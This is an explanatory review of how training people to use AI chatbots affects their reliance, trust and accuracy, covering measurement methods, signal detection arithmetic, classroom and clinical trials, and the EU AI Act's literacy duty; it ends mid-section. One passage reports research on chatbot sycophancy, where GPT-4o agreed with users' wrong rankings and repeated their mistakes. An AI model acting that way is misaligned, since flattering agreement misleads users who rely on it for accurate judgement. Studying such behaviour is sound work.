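# Short- and long-term effects of training people to use AI: reliance, performance and trust

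## What AI-use training is and what it might change

AI-use training teaches people what an AI system can do, how to ask it for something, and how to check its output. Much of it now concerns chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on large language models (LLMs), programs that write text by predicting the next word or piece of a word. Schools, hospitals and employers that offer this training hope that people will do better work with the AI, and that they will follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. A course can achieve one of these goals without the other, and either gain can fade, so it matters what a study measured and when.

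### Kinds of training

The cheapest form of training is a short explanatory text. A school can give one to thousands of people at almost no cost, but readers don't have to practise anything. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) wrote one for Estonian pupils in their last year of school. It explained that ChatGPT is a statistical model, described its main risks with screenshots of invented answers, and gave advice on writing prompts (the requests a user types). Pupils spent an average of 4.3 minutes on it.

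In prompting practice, learners use the system themselves. An early classroom pilot, *Learning to Prompt in the Classroom to Understand AI Limits* (2023), gave adolescents non-trivial tasks to do with ChatGPT so that they would encounter its limits first-hand. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop for French pupils aged 13 to 15. Small groups received a goal and a ready-made prompt, and predicted whether the prompt would produce a satisfactory answer. They then gave it to the model, judged the answer, and reworded the prompt or asked further questions if needed.

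Learners already get some feedback when they make a prediction and then see the result. Practice with feedback on AI errors centres on this, with learners judging one piece of output after another and finding out each time whether it was right. Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, built a Navy course for robotics trainees in the United States that comes close to this. Trainees operated AI systems in a simulated environment and learned to recognise when a system was failing, for instance when an image recogniser meets surroundings unlike those in its training images. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) reports a similar mix for second-year medical students, who had a lecture on the abilities and limits of AI and then did an exercise with a chatbot.

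Longer courses combine all of this. *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), the registration of a trial with doctors, required at least 10 hours of training in using ChatGPT-4o, wording prompts and evaluating output. The doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had completed 20 hours. In *Beyond Tool Adoption*, Liu and Levy (2026) describe teaching more than 330 people at North Carolina State University in workshops and for-credit courses. They saw stronger signs of critical evaluation where the teaching was sustained and tied to a discipline. However, they had no comparison group and no validated test before and after, so this is an observation by experienced teachers rather than a measured effect.

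### What it is easily confused with

People also learn by using AI without training, but they may not learn to check its output. Liu and Levy found their students clustered at two extremes, with some avoiding AI altogether and others treating its output as authoritative, and they warn against counting every exposure to AI as progress. Learning through use also complicates any long study, because over six months the people who got no training keep using chatbots too, and some may catch up with those who were trained.

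Warnings built into the interface are another remedy for the same problem. Puppart and Aru cite earlier work in which reminders to verify the answer, placed beside it, reduced both the acceptance of wrong advice and the rejection of right advice. Such reminders appear when the user is deciding whether to accept the answer. Training depends on the user remembering it when the screen may show no reminder, so its effect is more likely to fade over time than that of a warning.

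People can also be taught the task itself. A doctor who knows more medicine can catch more of an AI's medical errors without any lessons about AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Outside medicine, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with participants from Prolific, an online recruitment platform, on tutoring decisions. The tutors followed wrong AI suggestions less often overall, but the difference was not significant when the AI gave only its written reasoning. Because skill in the task partly protects people from AI errors, a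 course that practised the tasks used in the later test would mix learning the task with learning to use AI. Clerc and colleagues avoided this by keeping their science problems out of the workshop.

### Trust, reliance and two kinds of performance

Suppose a clinician reads 100 cases with an AI adviser that is right about 80 of them and wrong about 20. She accepts 72 of the right suggestions and 12 of the wrong ones. Her reliance is what she does with the suggestions. Accepting the 12 wrong ones is over-reliance, and rejecting 8 right ones is under-reliance. Her reliance is appropriate in the remaining 80 cases, where she accepts 72 right suggestions and rejects 8 wrong ones. She replaces 6 of those 8 wrong suggestions with the correct diagnosis. Rejecting a right diagnosis always leaves her with a wrong one, so her assisted performance is 78 correct cases (72 plus 6). Her unaided performance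 is the 70 she gets right on 100 similar cases without the AI.

Her trust is her belief that the AI will perform well, which a researcher usually has to measure by asking her. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes trust, a psychological state, from reliance, an action. Suppose she rates her trust in the adviser at 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. The invented figures below show how each of the four can change while the others stay the same.

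| What happens | Trust (1–7) | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct with the AI | Correct alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 72 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 78 | 70 |
| Her opinion of the AI improves | 6 | 72 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 78 | 70 |
| She checks more | 5 | 68 of 80 | 7 of 20 | 78 | 70 |
| The AI improves | 5 | 81 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 84 | 70 |
| Her own skill fades | 5 | 72 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 78 | 65 |

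Her opinion of the AI can improve without changing how she uses it, for example if her hospital requires her to double-check every suggestion. She may also accept more suggestions on a crowded shift without thinking any better of the AI because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload.

When she checks more, she accepts five fewer wrong suggestions and four fewer right ones. Once her own mistakes are counted, her score stays the same even though her reliance has changed. Real scores can also hide differences in reliance. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with the help of an LLM. But when the AI's answer carried a citation that supported it, they adopted correct advice more often (77% against 34% without one) and resisted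 incorrect advice much less often (35% against 92%).

An improvement in the AI makes training harder to evaluate, because a user's score can rise even if she has learned nothing. The clinician still accepts nine in ten right suggestions and six in ten wrong ones, but her score rises by six cases because the developer released a better model. Her own skill can also fade without lowering her score, provided that the cases she can no longer read alone are ones where she would have accepted the AI's correct answer anyway. Only a test without the AI would reveal this loss. Ibrahim and colleagues count the loss of diagnostic ability among the long-term risks in healthcare, and a doctor following a wrong AI diagnosis as a short-term risk.

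### How a trial isolates the effect of training

To credit a change to training, a researcher has to know what would have happened without it. Researchers estimate this with a comparison group of similar people who take the same tests at the same times but don't get the training. If a new AI model raises everyone's scores, the difference between the groups still reflects the training, unless trained people make better or worse use of the new model than untrained people.

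A randomised trial assigns people to groups by chance, so that the keener or more able ones don't end up concentrated in one group. Puppart and Aru assigned their pupils at random, and of the final 36, 19 read the full text and 17 read only its general introduction. Clerc and colleagues had to work around a school timetable, so whole classes either attended the workshop or did not. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. Differences between the classes, or between pupils who took the test and those who missed it, could explain part of any gap in the results.

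A trial can also randomise something other than the training. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in which all the doctors had completed AI training before being randomly assigned to work with or without an LLM. Those with the LLM scored 71.4% on diagnostic reasoning, against 42.6% for those with conventional resources only. This is a large effect of having the AI, but the trial doesn't show how much the training contributed, because no untrained doctors took part. The abstract nevertheless presents the result as a case for AI education. The LLM alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who consulted it, so even trained users did not get its full benefit. The registered design of *Trust or Verify?* has the same limit, because all the doctors take a course and are randomised only to AI recommendations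 with or without deliberate errors.

Studies score people on different scales, and researchers use an effect size to compare them. The commonest is Cohen's d:

d = (average of the trained group − average of the comparison group) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individuals scatter around their group's average. If trained clinicians get 74 cases right on average, untrained ones get 70, and the standard deviation is 8, then d = 4/8 = 0.5. Puppart and Aru follow the usual guide, in which 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A larger d doesn't necessarily mean more benefit to patients, because the same four extra correct cases would give d = 1 if the standard deviation were 4.

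Every estimate from a limited number of people is uncertain, so researchers add a confidence interval, a range of values that are compatible with the data. In the Pakistani trial, the adjusted gap between the groups was 27.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 22.8 to 32.2. If an interval includes zero, the data are also compatible with no effect, and researchers call the result not statistically significant. A small trial can easily produce such a result even when the course is useful.

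### Minutes, months and the law

Most studies of AI-use training test people within minutes of it. In Puppart and Aru's study, pupils took 23.6 minutes on average to complete the whole session, from the opening questions to the last of eight puzzles. Clerc and colleagues waited two days, a long delay for this field, and they call for studies of retention, meaning what people can still use later. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly against single-session tests because some effects of AI on its users grow with time or appear only after prolonged use. Participants also often differ from the professionals whom an employer would train. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), 20 of 22 studies of reliance on AI used lay people or online crowd workers.

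Employers have a legal reason to care about the long-term effects of training. According to Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025), Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act obliged providers of AI systems (those who develop them or put them on the market) and deployers (those who use them professionally) to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff from 2 February 2025. AI literacy is broader than AI-use training. The current Act's definition, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, covers the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way, and an awareness of its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

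The EU has since softened the duty. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote Article 4, so that providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. According to the preamble, the EU made the change because a stringent duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular. The new wording took effect on 27 July 2026. National authorities had been due to begin enforcing the old wording a week later, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy*. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) explains that organisations should document their training but need not certify anyone's competence. Stricter rules on competence and training remain for deployers of high-risk systems, such as some used in employment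 or education, but the same reform postponed the high-risk obligations for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027.

Neither version of Article 4 sets a time by which anyone must check whether the training still works. An employer can run a course in January, file the attendance list, and not know in July how staff are using an AI that its developer has probably updated since. To find out, the employer would need to check whether the gains from training last, whether staff update their beliefs about what the model can do as it changes, and how their trust in it changes over time.

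## How reliance and performance are measured

To tell whether training still helps six months later, researchers need a measure of reliance that is comparable over time. Counting the AI suggestions people accept isn't enough, because people often accept advice that matches what they already thought. The number of correct answers also depends on how good the AI is, so it doesn't measure reliance alone.

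### Answer, advice, final answer

The usual procedure comes from research on how people take advice from other people. A participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) bases two measures on this procedure. The first answer shows what the person would have done without the AI. For example, an AI that overlooks a tumour has misled a doctor who spotted it and then changed her mind, but not a doctor who had already overlooked it herself.

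Schemmer and colleagues leave out every case in which the first answer and the advice agree, because a person who then keeps her answer could be relying on the AI or on herself. The other cases give two shares:

relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's right answer / cases where the person was wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = refusals of the AI's wrong answer / cases where the person was right and the AI wrong

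Suppose a woman disagrees with the AI on 30 cases, and the AI is right in 20 of them and she is right in 10. She switches to the AI's answer in 8 of the 20 and keeps her own in 7 of the 10, so her relative AI reliance is 0.4 and her relative self-reliance is 0.7. Always switching would give her scores of 1 and 0, and never switching would give her 0 and 1, so she can score high on both only if she can tell when the AI is right and when she is.

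In the experiment that introduced these measures, about 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. In the group that received only the AI's advice, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. In the group that also saw the words behind the advice highlighted, relative AI reliance was higher, at 38.9%, a difference that was only just statistically significant, while relative self-reliance was about the same, at 69.5%. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (53.9% and 56.3%).

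These measures use only some of a test's questions. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions and found that people and AI disagreed in about a third of cases. Disagreements where the AI was right made up 21% of all cases, and those where it was wrong made up 13%. At those rates, a 20-question test would yield about four cases per person for relative AI reliance and two or three for relative self-reliance, far too few to judge an individual. Schemmer and colleagues got more usable cases by selecting reviews so that the AI was right on only 8 of 16, although its normal accuracy was 86%. But participants then see a less accurate AI than they would use at work, and people tend to under-rely on a system they find unreliable. Schemmer and colleagues withheld feedback during the main task, which gave participants less chance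 to notice that the AI was unreliable.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, used the same procedure with 184 people and 20 logic puzzles, and reported the two kinds of failure as ratios. Their "conservatism bias" compares how often people rejected right advice with how often they accepted it, after a wrong first answer. A value above 1 means rejection was more common. It was 0.54 when the AI's stated confidence matched its correctness and 6.29 when it didn't. "Automation bias", the matching ratio for giving up a right answer for a wrong one, rose only from 0.14 to 0.46. Misleading confidence therefore increased rejection of good advice much more than acceptance of bad advice, a difference that a single reliance score would have hidden.

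For numerical answers, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked people to estimate the number of chickpeas in a jar that held 403. Someone who first guesses 200, reads advice of 360 and settles on 280 has moved halfway toward the advice, which is a weight of 0.5. Whether the advice is good depends on the first guess, because advice that is too low still helps someone whose guess was even lower.

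Researchers disagree about whether to ask participants for an answer before showing them the AI's advice. Bo and colleagues argue that paid online participants have little stake in the task, and that showing them the advice immediately can produce artificially high over-reliance. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prefer to show the advice from the start. They point out that many real decisions involve no independent first judgement, and that people may cling to their first answer. The choice matters for evaluating training, because a course that teaches people to attempt a problem before consulting the AI could look useless if the test makes untrained people do the same.

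Both measures can also rise because people get better at the task itself. Schemmer, Bartos and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied 100 people who classified images with AI help. Those who learned more about the images became better at judging when to rely on themselves and, if they learned enough, when to rely on the AI. Researchers can check for this by comparing people's first answers, which they give without the AI.

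### Discrimination and readiness to accept

A person can refuse most wrong advice because she recognises it, or because she refuses most advice. Signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal from noise, separates these two possibilities. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to spotting wrong AI output, and Berger and colleagues built on their approach. Let H be the share of right advice that a person accepts and F the share of wrong advice that she accepts. Then:

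d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, giving 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. d′ (read "d-prime") measures how well someone distinguishes right advice from wrong. It is 0 when they accept both equally often, and it grows as the two acceptance rates move apart. c measures how readily someone accepts advice, whether right or wrong. It is negative for people who tend to accept advice and positive for people who tend to reject it.

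In an answer-first experiment, H is relative AI reliance and F is 1 minus relative self-reliance. Across their ten datasets, Berger and colleagues found that people adopted 34% of correct advice that contradicted their own answer and rejected 80% of wrong advice. These averages give a d′ of about 0.43, meaning people were poor at telling good advice from bad, and a c of about 0.63, meaning they were reluctant to take either. Because the AI was right 77% of the time, this reluctance hurt their performance more than it helped.

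The same calculation shows that participants in the hotel-review study could barely tell right advice from wrong when the advice was plain. They switched to right advice in 30% of the relevant cases and to wrong advice in 28%, for a d′ of about 0.04. Schemmer and colleagues took the relative self-reliance of 72% as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice, but participants were mostly staying with their first answer. With highlighted words, the rates were 39% and 31%, and d′ rose to about 0.23, which still indicates a weak ability to tell right advice from wrong.

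Accuracy depends both on how well people tell right AI advice from wrong and on how readily they accept advice, so accuracy alone cannot separate the two. Schoeffer and colleagues show this with an invented example of yes-or-no decisions, in which the AI is right 70% of the time and a person who accepts half of its advice at random scores 50%. One intervention cuts her acceptance to 30%, and she scores 60% because she rejects all the wrong advice, along with some that is right. Another intervention raises her acceptance to 90%, and she also scores 60%, even though she accepts all the wrong advice and rejects only right advice.

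Real data can show a similar pattern. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words, with or without help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. They applied signal detection to the puzzle itself, so a "hit" meant finding a theme that was there. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But people who received a recommendation needed less evidence to say that a theme was present, and knowing more about the task did not prevent this shift.

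### When scepticism costs accuracy

Training can change how readily people accept an AI's advice without making them better at telling right advice from wrong. In an invented example, an AI is right on 80 of 100 cases. A person who rejects its advice works the case out herself, may reach the AI's answer after all, and is right half the time. Before training, she accepts 90% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice. After training, she accepts 75% and 45%, and her expected accuracy falls from 80% to 75.5%.

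Before training, she accepts 72 right suggestions. She rejects 8 right and 8 wrong ones and gets half of those 16 cases right, for a total of 80 correct answers. After training, she accepts 60 right suggestions, rejects 20 right and 11 wrong ones, and gets half of those 31 cases right, for a total of 75.5. She now accepts fewer of the AI's errors but makes more errors overall.

The gap between her acceptance rates for right and wrong advice is still 30 percentage points, so she has become more sceptical of all advice. By d′, a stricter measure, she has become slightly worse at telling right advice from wrong (0.80, down from 1.03). If her willingness to accept advice had changed but her d′ had not, her acceptance of wrong advice would have fallen to about 36%.

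The result depends on the AI. With the same acceptance rates and other models, her scores would be:

| AI right on | Correct before training | Correct after training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 100 | 50 | 51.5 | +1.5 |
| 50 of 100 | 57.5 | 57.5 | 0 |
| 80 of 100 | 80 | 75.5 | −4.5 |
| 90 of 100 | 87.5 | 81.5 | −6 |

To derive the general rule, let p be the AI's accuracy and d the fall in acceptance, here 0.15 (not Cohen's d or d′). Let w be the person's own accuracy on cases the AI gets wrong, and r their accuracy on cases it gets right.

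- The AI is wrong on a share 1 − p of all cases. She now rejects an extra d of these. All of them would have been errors, and she gets a share w of them right, so she gains d × (1 − p) × w.
- The AI is right on a share p. She now rejects an extra d of these too. All of them would have been correct, and she gets a share 1 − r of them wrong, so she loses d × p × (1 − r).

Subtracting the loss from the gain gives:

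change in accuracy = d × [(1 − p) × w − p × (1 − r)]

In the example, this is 0.15 × (0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5) = −0.045, or 4.5 fewer correct answers per 100. The rule assumes that w and r also apply to the cases she newly rejects.

Multiplying out the brackets simplifies the change to d × (a − p), where a = (1 − p) × w + p × r is the person's own accuracy over all cases. Accepting less advice, whether right or wrong, therefore helps only if the person alone is more accurate than the AI. Berger and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their signal detection model, in which taking more advice improves performance when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when the person is more accurate. On yes-or-no questions, rejecting the AI's answer means giving the opposite one, so w is 1, r is 0, and the change is d × (1 − 2p). Accepting less advice then lowers accuracy whenever the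 AI is right more than half the time, which matches the formula that Schoeffer and colleagues derived for people who cannot tell right advice from wrong.

The same scepticism becomes less useful as the model improves. Suppose a course leaves a trainee with the lower acceptance rates, and over the next six months the AI goes from 50 right answers in 100 to 90. At first she gets as many cases right as an untrained colleague, but by the end she gets six fewer right. A researcher who compared only their scores might conclude that the training had worn off, when it had lasted and the AI had changed. Teaching her to tell right advice from wrong is safer, because the benefit shrinks as the AI makes fewer errors but doesn't turn into a loss. If she still accepted 90% of right advice and cut only her acceptance of wrong advice, from 60% to 45%, she would get 1.5 more cases right with an AI that is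 right on 80, and 0.75 more with one that is right on 90.

Bo and colleagues tested three changes to the way an LLM presents its advice. The 400 participants answered hard reasoning questions and estimated quantities. The changes reduced over-reliance, but they generally also made people less likely to follow good advice. Only a plain disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the reasoning questions.

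Accepting wrong advice is not always over-reliance. If a person cannot tell good advice from bad and the AI is more accurate than she is, her best policy is to accept all of its advice, including the errors. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore object to judging reliance case by case. People with AI help often score below the AI alone, which suggests they rely on it too little, yet most of their mistakes come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests they rely on it too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues instead compare each person with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the same information. They divide the shortfall into the part that comes from following the AI too often or too rarely and the part that comes from following it in the wrong cases. A course designer can use this division to decide whether to change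 how much advice people accept or teach them to choose better, but the researcher has to estimate what the ideal decision-maker would have achieved.

Accuracy also gives all errors equal weight. But a hospital might accept a few more false alarms to avoid one missed cancer, so some blanket scepticism about an AI's "no cancer" verdicts could be worthwhile there. Guo and colleagues allow for this by scoring decisions on their payoff.

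### Writing, coding and other open-ended work

Most of these measures require advice that is either right or wrong and that a person either accepts or rejects. The weight of advice allows for partial acceptance, but only when the answer is a number. A chatbot's draft of a report is harder to score this way, because it may contain nine sound claims and one false one, and the user may keep its structure, rewrite half of its sentences and ask for three revisions. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the usual measures can fail even for a simple recommendation, because a user might adopt the LLM's argument and still choose the other option. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) adds that students and AI produce such texts together over many steps, and that the quality of the result is a matter of judgement. It offers a questionnaire about types of reliance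 instead, which depends on students knowing and admitting how they used the AI.

Another approach compares the finished text with the AI's suggestion. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, had 47 people write about a short story and measured overlap in words, structure, meaning and sentiment. As a baseline, they also compared the suggestions with texts written without AI, whose writers had never seen them. Similarity in meaning did not differ significantly between the two groups of texts. On a scale where 1 means identical meaning, texts written with a suggestion scored 0.676 and texts written without one scored 0.642, because two people writing about the same story will say similar things anyway. Overlap in words, structure and sentiment did rise with AI help, mostly in the task where the AI supplied a complete answer. The researchers had checked the suggestions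 and removed any errors, so this was adoption rather than over-reliance.

Programming tools can log whether a developer accepts each AI suggestion. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found in industrial logs that accepted suggestions tended to come from developers and projects with a record of accepting more. An acceptance rate therefore partly reflects habit, and it doesn't show whether the code was correct. Recording how people check the code helps, but a check can fail. According to *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), one study of data analysis found that inspecting the data by eye was a successful check, while another found that it made people overconfident in wrong results.

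Sometimes there is no first answer to compare with, as when a student asks a chatbot because she doesn't know where to begin. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) handles this by coding 315 conversations between students and ChatGPT during university quizzes. For each conversation, the researchers recorded whether ChatGPT was correct, whether it addressed the student's question, whether the student followed it, and whether the final answer was right. This separates students who got the answer wrong because they ignored good advice from those who got it wrong because they followed bad advice, but it doesn't show whether a student who followed good advice would have solved the problem without it.

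Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging some uses by their outcome. By this standard, people over-rely on an LLM if they rely on it and miss their goal, and under-rely if they miss a goal they could have reached only with its help. A researcher can check the answer to a factual question at once, but the result of advice or a plan may take days or weeks to appear. Other causes can affect the result in that time, so a comparison group becomes even more important.

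They also suggest tracking which parts of an output people accept, and planting errors to see whether people verify what they read. A study of training could combine the two by giving each participant an AI-written briefing with 12 factual claims, 3 of them planted errors, and asking for a corrected version. A participant who keeps 8 of the 9 true claims and 1 of the 3 false ones has accepted 89% of the true claims and 33% of the false ones, so the researchers can again separate discrimination from readiness to accept. They would also have to record what she looked up, since she might cut a false claim just to save space. The method works only for errors that fit inside a single claim, so it would miss a user who corrects every fact in a briefing but adopts its one-sided framing.

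## What training changes on the day it is given

Training can change how people use an AI within the hour, but not always as its designers intended. Estonian pupils who read a short text rejected more of ChatGPT's correct answers and were not clearly better at rejecting its wrong ones. French pupils who attended a two-hour workshop questioned a chatbot more and did slightly better work with it, although the researchers had not assigned them at random. Practice with feedback on AI errors had no measurable benefit in two larger experiments.

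### A four-minute text

Puppart and Aru gave their 36 pupils eight maths puzzles from a competition for younger children. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of an answer from GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model released in 2024. Four of these answers were right and four were wrong. Pupils could accept the answer, or reject it and choose from four others. The comparison group had read only the general introduction, which took them 0.9 minutes on average.

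Pupils who had read the full text accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, against 55.9% in the comparison group. They also rejected 36.8% of the right answers, against 19.1%. The increase in under-reliance was statistically significant (d = 0.78), but the reduction in over-reliance was not (d = 0.25). Calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, the 95% interval for the change in over-reliance runs from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13. The study was too small to show whether the text helped pupils reject wrong answers, so the claim in its title that the text does not reduce over-reliance is stronger than the data support. The interval for under-reliance is a rise of 2 to 33 points, so that effect could be small.

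The pupils who read the full text were less ready to accept answers (the signal detection measure c was about −0.15, against about −0.51 in the comparison group) and showed no sign of being better at telling right answers from wrong ones (d′ was about 0.37, against about 0.73). Their acceptance fell more for right answers (18 points) than for wrong ones (7 points), but chance could easily explain that difference in groups this small, so they may not have become worse at telling the two apart.

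A general aversion to ChatGPT, created by the text, remains a plausible explanation. Puppart and Aru doubt it because pupils with such an aversion would also have accepted fewer wrong answers. But the pupils did accept somewhat fewer, and the data are compatible with a much larger fall.

This scepticism probably lowered the pupils' scores. Across both groups, pupils who rejected a wrong answer found the right one in only 22 of 69 cases. Rejecting a right answer always led to a mistake, because the researchers had removed ChatGPT's answer from the remaining options. If both groups were equally good at solving puzzles after rejecting an answer, pupils who read the full text each gained about 0.1 of the eight puzzles by rejecting more wrong answers and lost about 0.7 by rejecting more right ones. The loss would be smaller in ordinary use, where a pupil who distrusts a right answer may still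 work it out herself.

Some of ChatGPT's mistakes were easy to spot. Its solution to one puzzle gave an object a weight of −200 grams, but 19 of the 36 pupils accepted it. The full text did not make pupils take longer over their decisions (1.56 minutes on average, against 1.64). It isn't clear that more time would have helped, because pupils who spent longer on wrong answers accepted fewer of them, and the same was true of right answers.

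Pupils also could not use the text's advice on writing prompts during the test, because they were looking at screenshots and could not reword the question or ask the chatbot to check its work. Those who read the full text did report knowing more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly more about its limits, perhaps because they had already heard about them.

Other short texts have had better results. According to Puppart and Aru, Morrill and Noetel (2023) reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance with a text that took five minutes to read, so brevity alone doesn't explain the Estonian result. Puppart and Aru also cite a 2021 experiment in which Chiang and Yin reduced over-reliance by warning people that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data. That warning explained when to be careful, unlike a list of ChatGPT's general weaknesses. However, the earlier experiments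 used simulated AI systems, and people may treat a fluent chatbot differently.

### Practice in questioning a chatbot

Two days after the workshop, the pupils in the study by Clerc and colleagues solved six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which pupils could use or replace with their own. Three prompts were complete and three left out important information, but the researchers did not tell the pupils this. The 76 trained pupils used 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for the 40 untrained pupils. The groups used the complete prompts about equally often (74.4% for trained pupils and 79.2% for untrained pupils).

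Trained pupils therefore seem to have become more selective, since they mainly rejected the incomplete prompts, but the evidence for this is not statistically significant. The effect of training did not differ significantly between complete and incomplete prompts. The trained group was better at telling them apart (d′ of 0.53 against 0.28), but that difference was not significant either.

The results for the chatbot's answers are stronger. Trained pupils' judgements of whether an answer was correct depended more on whether the prompt had been complete, which suggests they were better at recognising an inadequate answer. After using an incomplete prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, against 27.9% for untrained pupils (d = 0.80). Both results cover only cases where pupils used the suggested prompt. Trained pupils used fewer of the incomplete ones, so the groups may not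 be fully comparable on these measures.

Trained pupils were also better at replacing prompts they rejected. Untrained pupils scored about 4 points out of 20 lower when they replaced a complete prompt than when they used it, while trained pupils scored no lower when they wrote their own. Scepticism lowers performance less when people know what to do after they reject something. The Estonian pupils had no such help, because a text about ChatGPT does not make maths puzzles easier to solve.

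Final scores averaged 11.4 out of 20 in the trained group and 10.3 in the untrained group, a difference that was just statistically significant. From the published standard deviations, d is about 0.3. The calculation treats pupils as independent, but the researchers assigned whole classes, so even this small difference is uncertain. The untrained pupils also had no alternative lesson. The trained pupils had just spent two hours learning to question a chatbot and could guess what the researchers hoped to see. Puppart and Aru, by contrast, told their pupils that the study was about motivation.

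A chatbot's advice also depends on what its users tell it. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied training users to deal with sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to agree with users even when the users are wrong. Sixty adults with little experience of chatbots completed four exercises about surviving an imagined emergency, two before training and two after. In each exercise they ranked their choices alone, discussed them with GPT-4o, and submitted a final ranking. The researchers scored the rankings by how closely they matched experts' rankings, giving more weight to the top places.

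All the participants watched a short video about AI and sycophancy. A second video gave 28 of them five general guidelines for writing clear prompts. The other 32 learned more about sycophancy and five ways to counter it, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt, asking for criticism and requesting evidence. The experiment compares two kinds of training, so it can't show whether either is better than none.

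Neither group's final rankings became measurably more accurate. Participants' first lists contained an average of 2.2 items outside the experts' top six, and each extra mistake predicted about 0.26 more mistakes in the chatbot's list. Training against sycophancy did not reduce the share of users' mistakes that the chatbot repeated, but it cut the odds of the chatbot repeating a mistake at the same place in the ranking to about a quarter of what they would otherwise have been (95% interval 0.09 to 0.73). The sycophancy group began with closer agreement between users and the chatbot on the order of the users' wrong items, so part of the later fall in that agreement may be a return to normal.

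Koyuturk and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may repeat users' mistakes even if it has no tendency to please them. An LLM is more likely to produce words that already appear in the conversation, so mentioning a wrong item can be enough to make the chatbot repeat it. If so, learners need to keep their first answer out of the prompt, even when a course has taught them to attempt the problem first. Asking the chatbot to be critical may not prevent the repetition once the mistake is in the conversation.

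### Practice with feedback on errors

Before chatbots were common, researchers tried to improve people's reliance on AI with tutorials on simpler systems. Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, concluded that tutorials in a suitable form can help "some people" rely on an AI more appropriately. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, then tested a tutorial meant to correct people's views of their own ability. As they expected, people who overrated themselves tended to ignore good advice. When the AI was right and they were wrong, they switched to its answer 27% of the time, against 58% for people who judged themselves accurately.

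In the experiment, 249 online participants answered two rounds of six logic questions with an AI that was right on four in each round. Between the rounds, they all answered four more questions, and the AI was wrong on two of them. Half the participants, chosen at random, received feedback on these four questions. They saw the right answer and, if they had missed it, an explanation of why it was right and theirs was wrong. The other half received none.

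Among the 87 tutorial participants who had misjudged their first score, the average error in self-assessment fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Those who had overrated themselves relied on the AI more appropriately in the second round. Their relative AI reliance rose from 24% to 36% and their relative self-reliance from 29% to 52%, although neither change met the study's strict significance threshold. Accuracy fell from 73% to 55% among those who had underrated themselves.

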